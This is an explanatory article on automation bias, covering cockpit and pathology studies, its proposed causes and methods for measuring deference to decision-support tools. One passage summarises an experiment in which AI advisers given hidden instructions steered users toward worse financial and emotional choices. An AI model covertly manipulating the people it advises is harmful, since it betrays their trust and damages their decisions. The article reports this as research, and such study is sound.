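# Measuring and reducing automation bias in decision-support tools: response templates and training order

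## What automation bias is and why it arises

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It now matters wherever people use decision-support tools, software that recommends an answer or action while a person makes the recorded decision.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a set of trials in which pilots flew a simulated trip. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that five indicators besides the alerting system's message could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the system displayed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that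 without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

A less dramatic form occurs in medicine, for example when a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells in an image of stained tissue while a tool displays its own estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gave this task to 28 trained pathology experts, who judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week gap, with the tool. Their performance improved overall with the tool, but in about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Some of those reversals may have happened without the tool, since an expert can read the same image differently on two days, and the study had no second unaided reading to show how often that happens.

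### Errors, reliance, trust and complacency

A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a pathologist enters 70% because the tool displays 70%, though the image shows far fewer tumour cells. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Lee and See (2004) describe in *Trust in automation* how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

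Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. As an example of under-reliance, Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefits. People often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even where it outperforms them. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

Over-reliance is a broader notion than automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that "bias" fits only if the person had access to contrary evidence, by which they mean evidence that someone with the expertise of the role could recognise with proper effort. A pathologist who accepts a wrong figure for an image too blurred to read has over-relied on the tool without showing automation bias. A test for automation bias therefore has to include contrary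 evidence in the case along with the wrong advice.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. A questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what users did, because people may trust a system they don't use, or use one they doubt. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment software especially reliable, yet preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk.

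Complacency is reduced monitoring. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links it to multiple-task load, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The review found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn against assuming that complacency causes omission errors, because these may also come from reasoning under uncertainty. If a tool seldom misses a tumour, the lack of an alert is evidence that there is none. Someone reading the scan who becomes less suspicious for that reason may be reasoning soundly and still miss a tumour.

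### The flight-simulation experiment of 1999

The errors people make with a tool prove little unless we know how often they would have erred without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates with and without a tool. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that displayed a message with the action to take for each event. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

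In six of the 100 events, the aid gave no instruction, and in six others it displayed a wrong one that the gauges or map contradicted.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 on which the aid was silent | missed 2.44 on average (41%) | missed 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | followed 3.92 on average (65%) | no comparison possible |
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
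| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

The difference between 41% and 3% measures the effect, since both groups faced the same events with the same gauges. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions.

The students without an aid outperformed the others, as the published abstract says, but only on the events where the aid failed. Over the whole session the aided group did better, because it gained about eleven correct responses where the aid worked and lost about six where it did not. On those figures, if users behaved the same way throughout and every event mattered equally, the aid would stop being a net benefit once it failed on roughly one event in five. In a real cockpit or clinic, events do not matter equally, and one missed fire can outweigh many gauge readings. The participants were also undergraduates earning course credit, so the exact rates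 should not be applied to professionals, although the engine-fire trials found automation bias in pilots too.

### Four proposed causes

Skitka's leading explanation is that people stop checking to save effort, because checking takes attention and the aid is usually right. To find out whether people fail to look at other information or look and then discount it, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges pointed to different engines. The scenario stated the reliability of each source side by side. The preference for the computer disappeared, with an average choice of 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). This favours the explanation that people fail to look, though reading a scenario with stated reliabilities is very different from monitoring a busy screen.

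In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a cost-benefit model and tested it in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones, because checking the explanation was then much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to read and when correct answers paid more. If effort is the cause, the remedy is to make checking easier or mistakes more consequential. A reminder alone does neither, and commission errors did not fall when Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction in a second flight-simulation study, with 144 students. Mazes are an easy test for this account, though, because a highlighted path is either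 open or blocked, and few clinical explanations are so easy to check.

Automation bias may also arise because users believe the tool knows better than they do. In the 1999 design, students who thought the aid improved their accuracy made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59). Jovchevski and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a trust game by Klingbeil and others (2024), in which players first judged for themselves whether a partner would cooperate. Among players who thought this very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Saving effort does not easily explain why players would follow the AI-labelled advice after reaching the opposite judgement themselves.

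Correcting the belief by telling users how often the tool fails, and in which kinds of case, may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Skitka's aided students underrated their aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Jovchevski and colleagues also report that, in work by Dzindolet and colleagues, explaining why an aid might err raised people's trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

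Anchoring is a third candidate. Someone who sees a number first tends to start from it and adjust too little. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

final odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An ideal reasoner has all three exponents equal to 1, and an anchored one has β above 1. Suppose a pathologist starts with even odds, the tissue image favours "benign" by 3 to 1, and the tool's verdict favours "malignant" by 2 to 1. An ideal reasoner would reach odds of 3 × ½ = 1.5 in favour of benign. With β = 2, the odds become 3 × ¼ = 0.75, so the diagnosis changes to malignant even though the pathologist has looked at all the evidence. Overestimating the tool's reliability would produce the same change, so researchers cannot distinguish the two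 causes from final answers alone.

The remedies differ. If adjustment takes time, more time should help, and in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment it did reduce anchoring to the AI's answer. Their second experiment gave people extra time when the AI's confidence was low. This helped when the AI's low-confidence answer was wrong, but overall performance was about the same as under other ways of allotting time. A more direct remedy is to hide the advice until the user has answered. Rosbach and colleagues also report anchoring. The tool's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and it had more influence under time pressure. Nearly equal weight is not clearly a fault, however, because by the standard they quote, going halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational.

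The remaining explanation is social. People work less hard in groups, and Skitka suggested that they treat the computer as another member of the crew and feel less responsible for the result. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66, the highest in the study). Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested accountability with airline-style cockpits and professional displays and found that imposing it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. In the 144-student study, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone.

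These causes can operate together. It helps to find out whether users who accepted wrong advice had looked at the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call the automation bias weak if they had not and strong if they had. Making advice easier to check is a sensible response to the weak form, but it will do little for a pathologist who has studied the image, reached the right figure and then abandoned it for the wrong advice.

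### Response templates and the two meanings of order

Most of these causes act through features that a designer controls. A response template is the fixed format of an exchange with the tool, made up of an advice layout and an answer form. The advice layout is what the tool shows and how it shows it. The pathologist might see a large "70%", the same figure with a confidence score, or the suspect cells outlined with no figure. The answer form is what the user fills in. It might be an empty box, a slider already set to 70%, or an "accept" button beside a "reject" button that opens a required comment field. The pre-set slider risks automation bias through two of these causes, because it makes agreement the easiest action and also supplies an anchor.

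An early cockpit study suggests how much the format may matter. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The automated version also sensed the aircraft's state automatically, so we cannot attribute the gap to layout alone.

"Order" can refer to a single case or to a whole training course. Within a case, the user either records an answer before seeing the advice (unaided-first) or sees the advice before recording anything (advice-first). Training order is the sequence in which learners meet unaided cases, aided cases, correct advice and wrong advice. A hospital can choose the two independently. For example, it might give trainees a month of unaided images and then put them on a system that always shows the advice first. Anchoring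 is mainly a reason to care about the order within a case, while belief in the tool's superiority is more a matter for training, because it grows or shrinks as learners see the tool get cases right or wrong.

### Why the aim is selective reliance

Following advice is often the right thing to do. Jovchevski and colleagues regard strong automation bias as a moral failing, but they accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on judgements they cannot check. People also don't always give advice too much weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average only about 30% of the way towards outside advice.

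A designer who aims only to reduce reliance on a tool can increase errors. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no verdict on 100 scans and is right on 90. A clinician who accepts every verdict makes 10 errors. A generally warier clinician who rejects a tenth of the verdicts at random overturns nine right ones and one wrong one, and makes 18 errors. A third clinician rejects six of the wrong verdicts and two of the right ones, and makes six errors. The second and third clinicians disagree with the tool about equally often (ten times and eight), so counting disagreements would not show which of them is safer.

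The third clinician has a reason tied to the case. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who judges an applicant with irregular income creditworthy, but without much confidence. The scoring system returns "high risk". The officer knows that the system's data under-represent people with gig-economy earnings, but defers to it anyway because it has usually been accurate. That record is a good reason to follow the score for most applicants, but the officer knows why it might be wrong for this one.

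## Measuring deference by comparing answers before and after advice

A record of final answers rarely shows whether a tool influenced them. A loan officer who rates an applicant "high risk" may have deferred to the tool's score or doubted the applicant from the start. The most direct way to find out is to ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards.

Psychologists first used this method to study advice between people. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced what researchers now call the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the "advisor" only offers an opinion. In a typical experiment, the judge estimates the distance between two cities, sees the advisor's estimate and may then revise. Studies of decision-support tools put the tool in the advisor's place. *From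 Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tested whether people follow a tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice.

### The procedure

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version that many later studies have adopted. Its 200 participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with the help of a text classifier. A test of this kind has five steps.

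1. Choose cases with known right answers and enough evidence to reach them. Try the cases on a few people without the tool, because a case that nobody gets right alone cannot show anyone abandoning a right answer.
2. Decide where the advice will be wrong. These seeded errors can be the tool's own mistakes or invented ones. Schemmer and colleagues used real mistakes. Their classifier was right on 86% of reviews, but they picked 16 reviews on which it was right eight times and wrong eight times.
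3. Ask for a first answer and a confidence rating before any advice appears. The hotel study used a seven-point confidence scale.
4. Show the advice, in the layout that the real tool will use.
5. Ask for a final answer and a second confidence rating. Give no feedback until the session ends, because users who learn which advice was wrong will treat the rest differently. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback on two practice reviews only, and paid 12 cents for each right answer.

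The tool's real mistakes are better test material than invented ones, if there are enough of them. Users may learn to recognise the kinds of case that a tool tends to get wrong, but they can't do this if the tester inserts invented errors at random. Rosbach and colleagues ran a working cell detector on their tissue images so that the experts would face realistic errors.

Choosing how many errors the tool makes in the test involves a trade-off. If it is wrong half the time, the test includes many cases of wrong advice, but attentive users will come to distrust the tool. The test may then understate how readily they would follow a tool that errs once in twenty cases.

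The first confidence rating helps to interpret a switch, because a user who was sure of their answer abandons a real judgement by taking the tool's, while a user who was guessing loses little. In the pathology study, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the tool's figures.

### Four outcomes and two rates

On a yes-or-no question, a user who disagrees with the tool can switch to its answer or keep their own, and either choice can be right or wrong.

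| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | right switch |
| wrong | right | wrong | wrong hold (under-reliance) |
| right | wrong | right | right hold |
| right | wrong | wrong | wrong switch (over-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four counts into two rates:

relative AI reliance = right switches ÷ (right switches + wrong holds)

relative self-reliance = right holds ÷ (right holds + wrong switches)

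Comparing a user's answers before and after advice gives two rates: the share of their initial mistakes that they corrected after right advice, and the share of their initially right answers that they kept after wrong advice.

A tester needs to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a user can get a perfect score on either one without thinking. Someone who accepts all advice has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse. A person who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will score about 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second. The two rates add up to about 1 for any frequency of random switching, so a sum clearly above 1 indicates selective reliance.

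By that standard, the participants in the hotel study were barely selective. Those who saw a plain verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. This means they gave up a wrong answer in 29.6% of the cases where the advice was right, and a right answer in 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. A second group, which was also shown which words had influenced the classifier, switched in 38.9% of cases when the advice was right and 30.6% when it was wrong. That gap is wider, though the improvement in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05).

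Reading one rate alone can make a decline look like an improvement. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever from lists of symptoms, using two tools in random order. One tool had learned from balanced data and the other from data with far too many dengue cases. With the skewed tool, people were less willing to change their answers at all, even when switching would have corrected a mistake. Relative AI reliance was only 0.12, against 0.55 with the balanced tool. Relative self-reliance was higher with the skewed tool (0.75 against 0.58), which on its own would suggest that people had become better at resisting wrong advice.

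### Why agreement reveals nothing about influence

Neither rate includes cases in which the first answer already matched the advice. If a clinician answers "tumour", the tool's verdict is also "tumour" and the clinician keeps that answer, the record is the same whether the clinician weighed the advice, ignored it or never read it. For the same reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only for cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

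Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies they examined took what they call the traditional view, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the user would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a person who erred because of the tool's advice and one who could not have solved the case anyway. The difference is also practical, because the first person needs help resisting wrong advice and the second needs help with the task.

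The test misses harm that can occur when the tool agrees with the clinician. If the tool repeats a clinician's mistake, the clinician may feel reassured and stop looking, when another look would have exposed the mistake. A jump in confidence between the two ratings is only weak evidence that this has happened.

Users sometimes abandon an answer that the tool has just confirmed. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these reversals because the user has followed neither the advice nor the first answer. The reversals are still worth counting separately, since they show roughly how often people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. When there are three or more possible answers, the user and the tool can also disagree and both be wrong. A user who then switches to the tool's answer replaces one mistake with another, and the switch is not included in either rate.

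### A worked example with 100 cases

An invented example shows how much the choice of figure matters. A clinician reads 100 scans and answers yes or no to whether each shows a tumour. The tool's advice is wrong on 20 of them. On those 20, the clinician's first answer is right 12 times, and the clinician switches to the wrong advice in 3 of those 12. On the 80 scans with right advice, the first answer is wrong 24 times, and the clinician switches to the right advice in 18 of those 24. When the first answer matches the advice, the clinician never changes it.

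| | Advice right (80) | Advice wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the advice | 56, all right | 8, all wrong |
| Clinician switched | 18 right switches | 3 wrong switches |
| Clinician held | 6 wrong holds | 9 right holds |

Researchers can compute at least eight summary measures from these counts. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for several, including agreement, switching and accuracy after an initial disagreement.

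| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often was the final answer right? | (56 + 18 + 9) ÷ 100 | 83%, up from 68% at first |
| How often did it match the advice? | (56 + 8 + 18 + 3) ÷ 100 | 85% |
| How often did the clinician switch after disagreeing? | 21 ÷ 36 | 58% |
| How often was the final answer right after a disagreement? | 27 ÷ 36 | 75% |
| In what share of all cases did wrong advice spoil a right answer? | 3 ÷ 100 | 3% |
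| In what share of the cases at risk did it do so? | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| How often did right advice fail to correct a wrong answer? | 6 ÷ 24 | 25% |
| How often did the final answer match wrong advice? | 11 ÷ 20 | 55% |

Of the 85 answers that matched the advice, 64 already matched before the advice appeared, so 85% agreement doesn't show that the clinician accepts almost any advice. It also doesn't show whether the advice improved accuracy. If the clinician had made 9 right switches and 12 wrong ones, agreement would still be 85%, but accuracy would have fallen from 68% to 65%.

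Together, the clinician and the tool reach 83% accuracy, compared with 68% for the clinician alone and 80% for the tool alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the two together outperform each alone, as they do here. But the 15-point gain is a net figure. Per 100 cases, the clinician corrects 18 mistakes after seeing the advice and makes 3 new ones, and the 18 corrections don't help a patient harmed by a new mistake.

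The 3% and the 25% describe the same three wrong switches. A hospital manager who wants to know how many patients' scans the clinician will misread because of the tool needs the 3%, but that figure depends on both the clinician and how often the tool errs. If the tool were wrong on only 4 scans in 100 and the clinician behaved as before, the 3% would drop to about 0.6%. The 25% would stay the same because it measures how readily this clinician gives up a right answer, so it is better for comparing two layouts or two groups of trainees. But it rests on only 12 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%, so a real test has to pool many users or include many more seeded errors.

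Wrong holds also occur in 25% of the cases where they are possible, but there are six, twice as many as wrong switches. If all mistakes are equally serious, this clinician would gain more from accepting right advice more often than from rejecting wrong advice more often.

The 55% would lead a designer to the opposite conclusion. Of the 17 final errors, 11 match wrong advice and only 6 come from rejecting right advice, so over-reliance looks like the main problem. Guo and colleagues criticise the usual measures for such contradictions. The tool was right in 24 of the 36 disagreements, and the clinician switched to its answer in 21, slightly less often than would have been best.

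Their alternative starts from an ideal chooser, who takes the better of the first answer and the advice whenever they disagree. If the scans contain enough evidence to decide each time, that chooser gets 92 right and misses only the eight cases where the first answer and the advice are both wrong. The clinician got 83, nine fewer. A chooser limited to the clinician's 21 switches, but who made them in the cases where switching helped most, would get 89. So three of the nine lost answers come from switching too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and six come from switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Signal detection theory can separate losses in a related way without needing a first answer.

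The two losses may need different remedies. A clinician who switches too seldom may underestimate the tool, and publishing its measured accuracy could help. One who switches in the wrong cases may need a better display of the evidence or a stronger reason to study it. A score of 92 may still be unattainable. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the tool's errors follow no pattern a person could recognise, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate overall, the person or the tool. Here that means accepting every verdict from the tool, which gives a score of 80.

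### Weight of advice for numerical answers

When the answer is a number, users can move part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the tool displays 70% and the final estimate is 55%, the weight is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist kept the first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the tool's figure. A negative weight means they moved away from the tool's figure, and a weight above 1 means they went beyond it.

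The formula does not include the right answer. If the true figure is 70%, the pathologist's move reduced the error by 15 points. If it is 40%, the move increased the error by 15 points. To measure over-reliance, a tester has to calculate the weight separately for cases where the advice was better than the first estimate and cases where it was worse.

Users with a mean weight of 0.5 may always move halfway toward the advice, or they may adopt it completely in half the cases and ignore it in the rest. The mean does not distinguish these habits, and the second leaves users more exposed to a single large error, so it is worth plotting the individual weights before averaging them.

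The formula breaks down when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Close to that point it becomes erratic. With a first estimate of 68%, advice of 70% and a final estimate of 74%, the weight is 3, although the pathologist moved only six points. Many researchers replace values outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest limit. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, this can hide the true size of the effect. Their study used a version that always stays within the range:

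|final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The drawback is that the score does not distinguish moving towards the advice from moving away from it. If the first estimate is again 40% and the advice 70%, a pathologist who revises to 50% scores 0.33, and so does one who revises to 10%.

The choice of cases also affects measured deference. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discounted it more. A tester who plants only gross errors in the advice will therefore tend to find less deference than one who plants subtle errors. A comparison of two versions of a tool should keep the distance between typical first answers and the advice about the same in both.

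### What the 7% in the pathology study means

Rosbach and colleagues used both kinds of measure, and their headline figure shows why the denominator matters. The 28 experts gave 560 estimates with the tool. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it and the reference value fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing.

In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts moved to the tool's side of the threshold after giving an unaided estimate on the other side. Of these switches, 29 were right and 38 were wrong. The automation bias rate is the share of all aided estimates that were wrong switches, or 7% (38 ÷ 560).

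That denominator includes every case in which a wrong switch was impossible, because the tool was right or the expert was initially wrong. The 7% therefore corresponds to the 3% in the invented example. The rate among cases at risk, where wrong advice followed a correct first estimate, must be higher. If there were 150 such cases, for instance, it would be 25%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% an earlier review found in other medical fields. Such figures vary with each tool's error rate, so their similarity is weak evidence that the clinicians were equally susceptible.

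Wrong switches could outnumber right ones even though the experts performed better with the tool, because the improvement was in the average distance from the reference value, while a switch occurs only when an estimate crosses the threshold. Suppose the reference value is 27%, the expert first says 30%, the tool displays 20% and the final estimate is 24%. The error is three points both times, but this is a wrong switch because the estimate has crossed the threshold. A correction from 90% to 60% when the reference value is 55% is a large improvement but not a switch. Which measure matters more depends on whether the laboratory acts on the number itself or only on which side of the threshold it falls.

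For half the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. Wrong switches occurred in 19 out of 280 cases both with and without it. The final estimates after these switches missed the reference value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Each average is based on only 19 estimates, and the researchers ran no significance test on them. They also acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference in how often wrong switches occurred.

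To estimate anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the tool's figure. The weights were 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the tool's figure. If an expert gave two images the same first estimate but the tool's figures differed by 10 points, the final estimates would differ by about 4.4 points on average. The tool's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

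Some of that 0.44 may not be anchoring. An expert who ignored the tool and read the image again would still tend to give an estimate that rose and fell with the tool's figure, because both depend on the number of tumour cells in the same tissue. However, Rosbach and colleagues found that the pull towards the tool's figure persisted, though more weakly, when that figure was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate, which a second reading alone would not easily explain.

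### When the first answer changes the result

The main flaw of the before-and-after method is that asking for a first answer may itself reduce deference. By the time the advice appears, the user has examined the evidence and recorded an answer, and either could make wrong advice easier to resist. Many tools show their advice before the user has recorded anything, so a before-and-after test of such a tool can understate the automation bias it causes in actual use.

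Experiments show that the order of answer and advice matters, but answering first does not always reduce the influence of advice. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) ran five studies comparing people who made their own estimate before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Some Advice on Advice*, reports that those who answered first were less influenced by bad advice and more accurate overall. But people who saw the advice first also tended to adjust away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. Asking for a first answer can therefore bring people closer to good advice as well as protect them from bad advice, so a test that asks for one may overestimate or underestimate how much people ordinarily defer.

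First answers can also be a poor baseline, because participants who know they will get a second chance may put less effort into the first attempt. That would produce more wrong first answers and more switches to the right answer, making the tool seem more useful than it is. Paying participants for the accuracy of both answers makes this less likely.

Over a long session, the tool may influence the first answers too. In the study by von Felten and colleagues, each person judged 60 cases with each tool. With the skewed tool, people chose dengue more and more often as the session went on, even before seeing the advice. With the balanced tool, they chose it less often. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it needs repeating. Someone who has picked up the tool's skew will answer "dengue" before seeing the same advice, and the case will count as agreement rather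 than deference, so measured deference can fall while the tool's influence grows.

Testers can reveal the main flaw by adding an advice-first control group. Its members see the same cases and advice as the before-and-after group, including the seeded errors, but answer only once, with the advice already on the screen. If the tester assigns people to the groups at random, any difference between this group's answers and the before-and-after group's final answers is the effect of asking for a first answer. A third group, which works without advice, provides the baseline that the advice-first group lacks.

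Suppose the tester in the 100-case example adds both groups, with these average results:

| Group | Wrong on the 20 cases with wrong advice | Wrong on the 80 cases with right advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 24 | 68% |
| First answer, then advice | 11 | 6 | 83% |
| Advice first | 14 | 3 | 83% |

Wrong advice added three errors in the before-and-after group and six in the advice-first group. The before-and-after test would therefore have measured only half the harm the tool does in its usual form, where advice comes first. It would also have missed some of the benefit, because right advice prevented 18 errors in the before-and-after group and 21 in the advice-first group. Overall accuracy was the same in both groups, so a tester who compared only accuracy would conclude that asking for a first answer had no effect.

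If the no-advice group's answers are better than the before-and-after group's first answers, people in the before-and-after group may have been putting less effort into their first answers. If the two sets of answers are similar at first but diverge during the session, the tool has probably begun to influence the first answers.

None of these groups shows how often people would have changed their answers anyway. Measuring that requires a control group that answers twice with no advice in between. If the control group abandons a right first answer in one of the 12 cases at risk, the advice caused only about two of the three wrong switches. A control group matters most when the two answers are far apart in time, as in the pathology study. The advantage of a long gap is that few people will remember their first answers or feel bound by them.

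Few testers have the resources to run all four groups, and the choice of which to keep should depend on how the tool will work in practice. If it will require an unaided answer in every case, the before-and-after group already resembles real use, and the most useful addition is the group that answers twice without advice. If it will show its advice at once, the advice-first and no-advice groups matter most. Assigning each user to one group is safer than asking the same person for a first answer in only some cases, because the habit of judging a case before looking at the advice may carry over to the others.

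## Measuring deference without a first answer or a known right answer

Asking for a first answer is often impractical. A nurse who watches a monitor all night has no set moment to record one, and an analyst who builds a report with a tool may never form a complete answer alone. Asking first may also change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. Some decisions, such as which of two sound statistical methods to use, have no right answer to mark people against. In all these cases, a tester can still measure deference by controlling what advice people receive and comparing what they decide.

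### Assigning the advice at random

For each case, the most direct design randomly assigns users to see no advice, right advice or wrong advice, and each user answers only once. Because the same case appears in all three conditions, its difficulty cannot explain a difference in error rates. This matters because real tools tend to fail on hard cases, where people make mistakes too.

Suppose 30 clinicians each read 100 scans. For each clinician, the software picks 20 scans at random to show without advice, 70 to show with a right verdict and 10 to show with a wrong one. The tool is then right seven times in eight, so the clinicians have little reason to give up on it. The results of this invented test are:

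| Condition | Answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 600 | 30% |
| Right advice | 2,100 | 12% |
| Wrong advice | 300 | 48% |

Wrong advice raised the error rate by 18 percentage points, and right advice lowered it by 18. If we assume that wrong advice never corrects anyone and right advice never misleads anyone, then wrong advice spoiled 18 of every 70 answers that would have been right (26%), and right advice corrected 18 of every 30 that would have been wrong (60%). A before-and-after test yields similar rates but requires people to record a first answer. Nobody did so here, so the tester cannot tell which individual answers changed.

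The estimate of the added error is imprecise because few answers involved wrong advice. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 25 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because answers from the same clinician resemble one another.

A tester who compares only advised with unadvised cases can miss both the rejection of good advice and the acceptance of bad advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with a diagnostic tool that performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists. Access to the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and they frequently overrode its high-confidence predictions. An average change of zero could result from either error or some of each, and testing right and wrong advice as separate conditions shows which occurred.

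Averages can also hide differences between users. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter reports that 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, and that the six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the tool. Six is a small group, though, and people picked for high unaided scores tend to score lower on a second test, with or without a tool.

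Researchers can also randomise the adviser instead of the advice on each case. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Some participants consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others consulted one with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. The steering advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. These figures compare bad advice with neutral advice, because the comparison group also had an adviser. The difference between bad advice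 and no advice could be larger or smaller.

### Separating sensitivity from the evidence threshold

A tool can raise the number of tumours that a clinician finds without making the clinician better at recognising them. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that every scan gives the clinician an impression, weak or strong, that a tumour is present. Scans with tumours give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from scans with and without tumours overlap in strength. The clinician answers "yes" whenever the impression is stronger than some evidence threshold.

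The calculation uses the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. H is the share of scans with tumours on which the clinician says yes, and F is the share of scans without tumours on which the clinician says yes.

sensitivity: d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

evidence threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84. A d' of 0 means the clinician cannot tell the two kinds of scan apart. A c of 0 means the threshold lies halfway between the average healthy scan and the average scan with a tumour. A negative c means the threshold is lower, so the clinician says yes on weaker evidence.

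Suppose a clinician reads 100 scans with tumours and 100 without, first alone and then, with a comparable set, using a tool.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| With the tool | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.69 | −0.43 |

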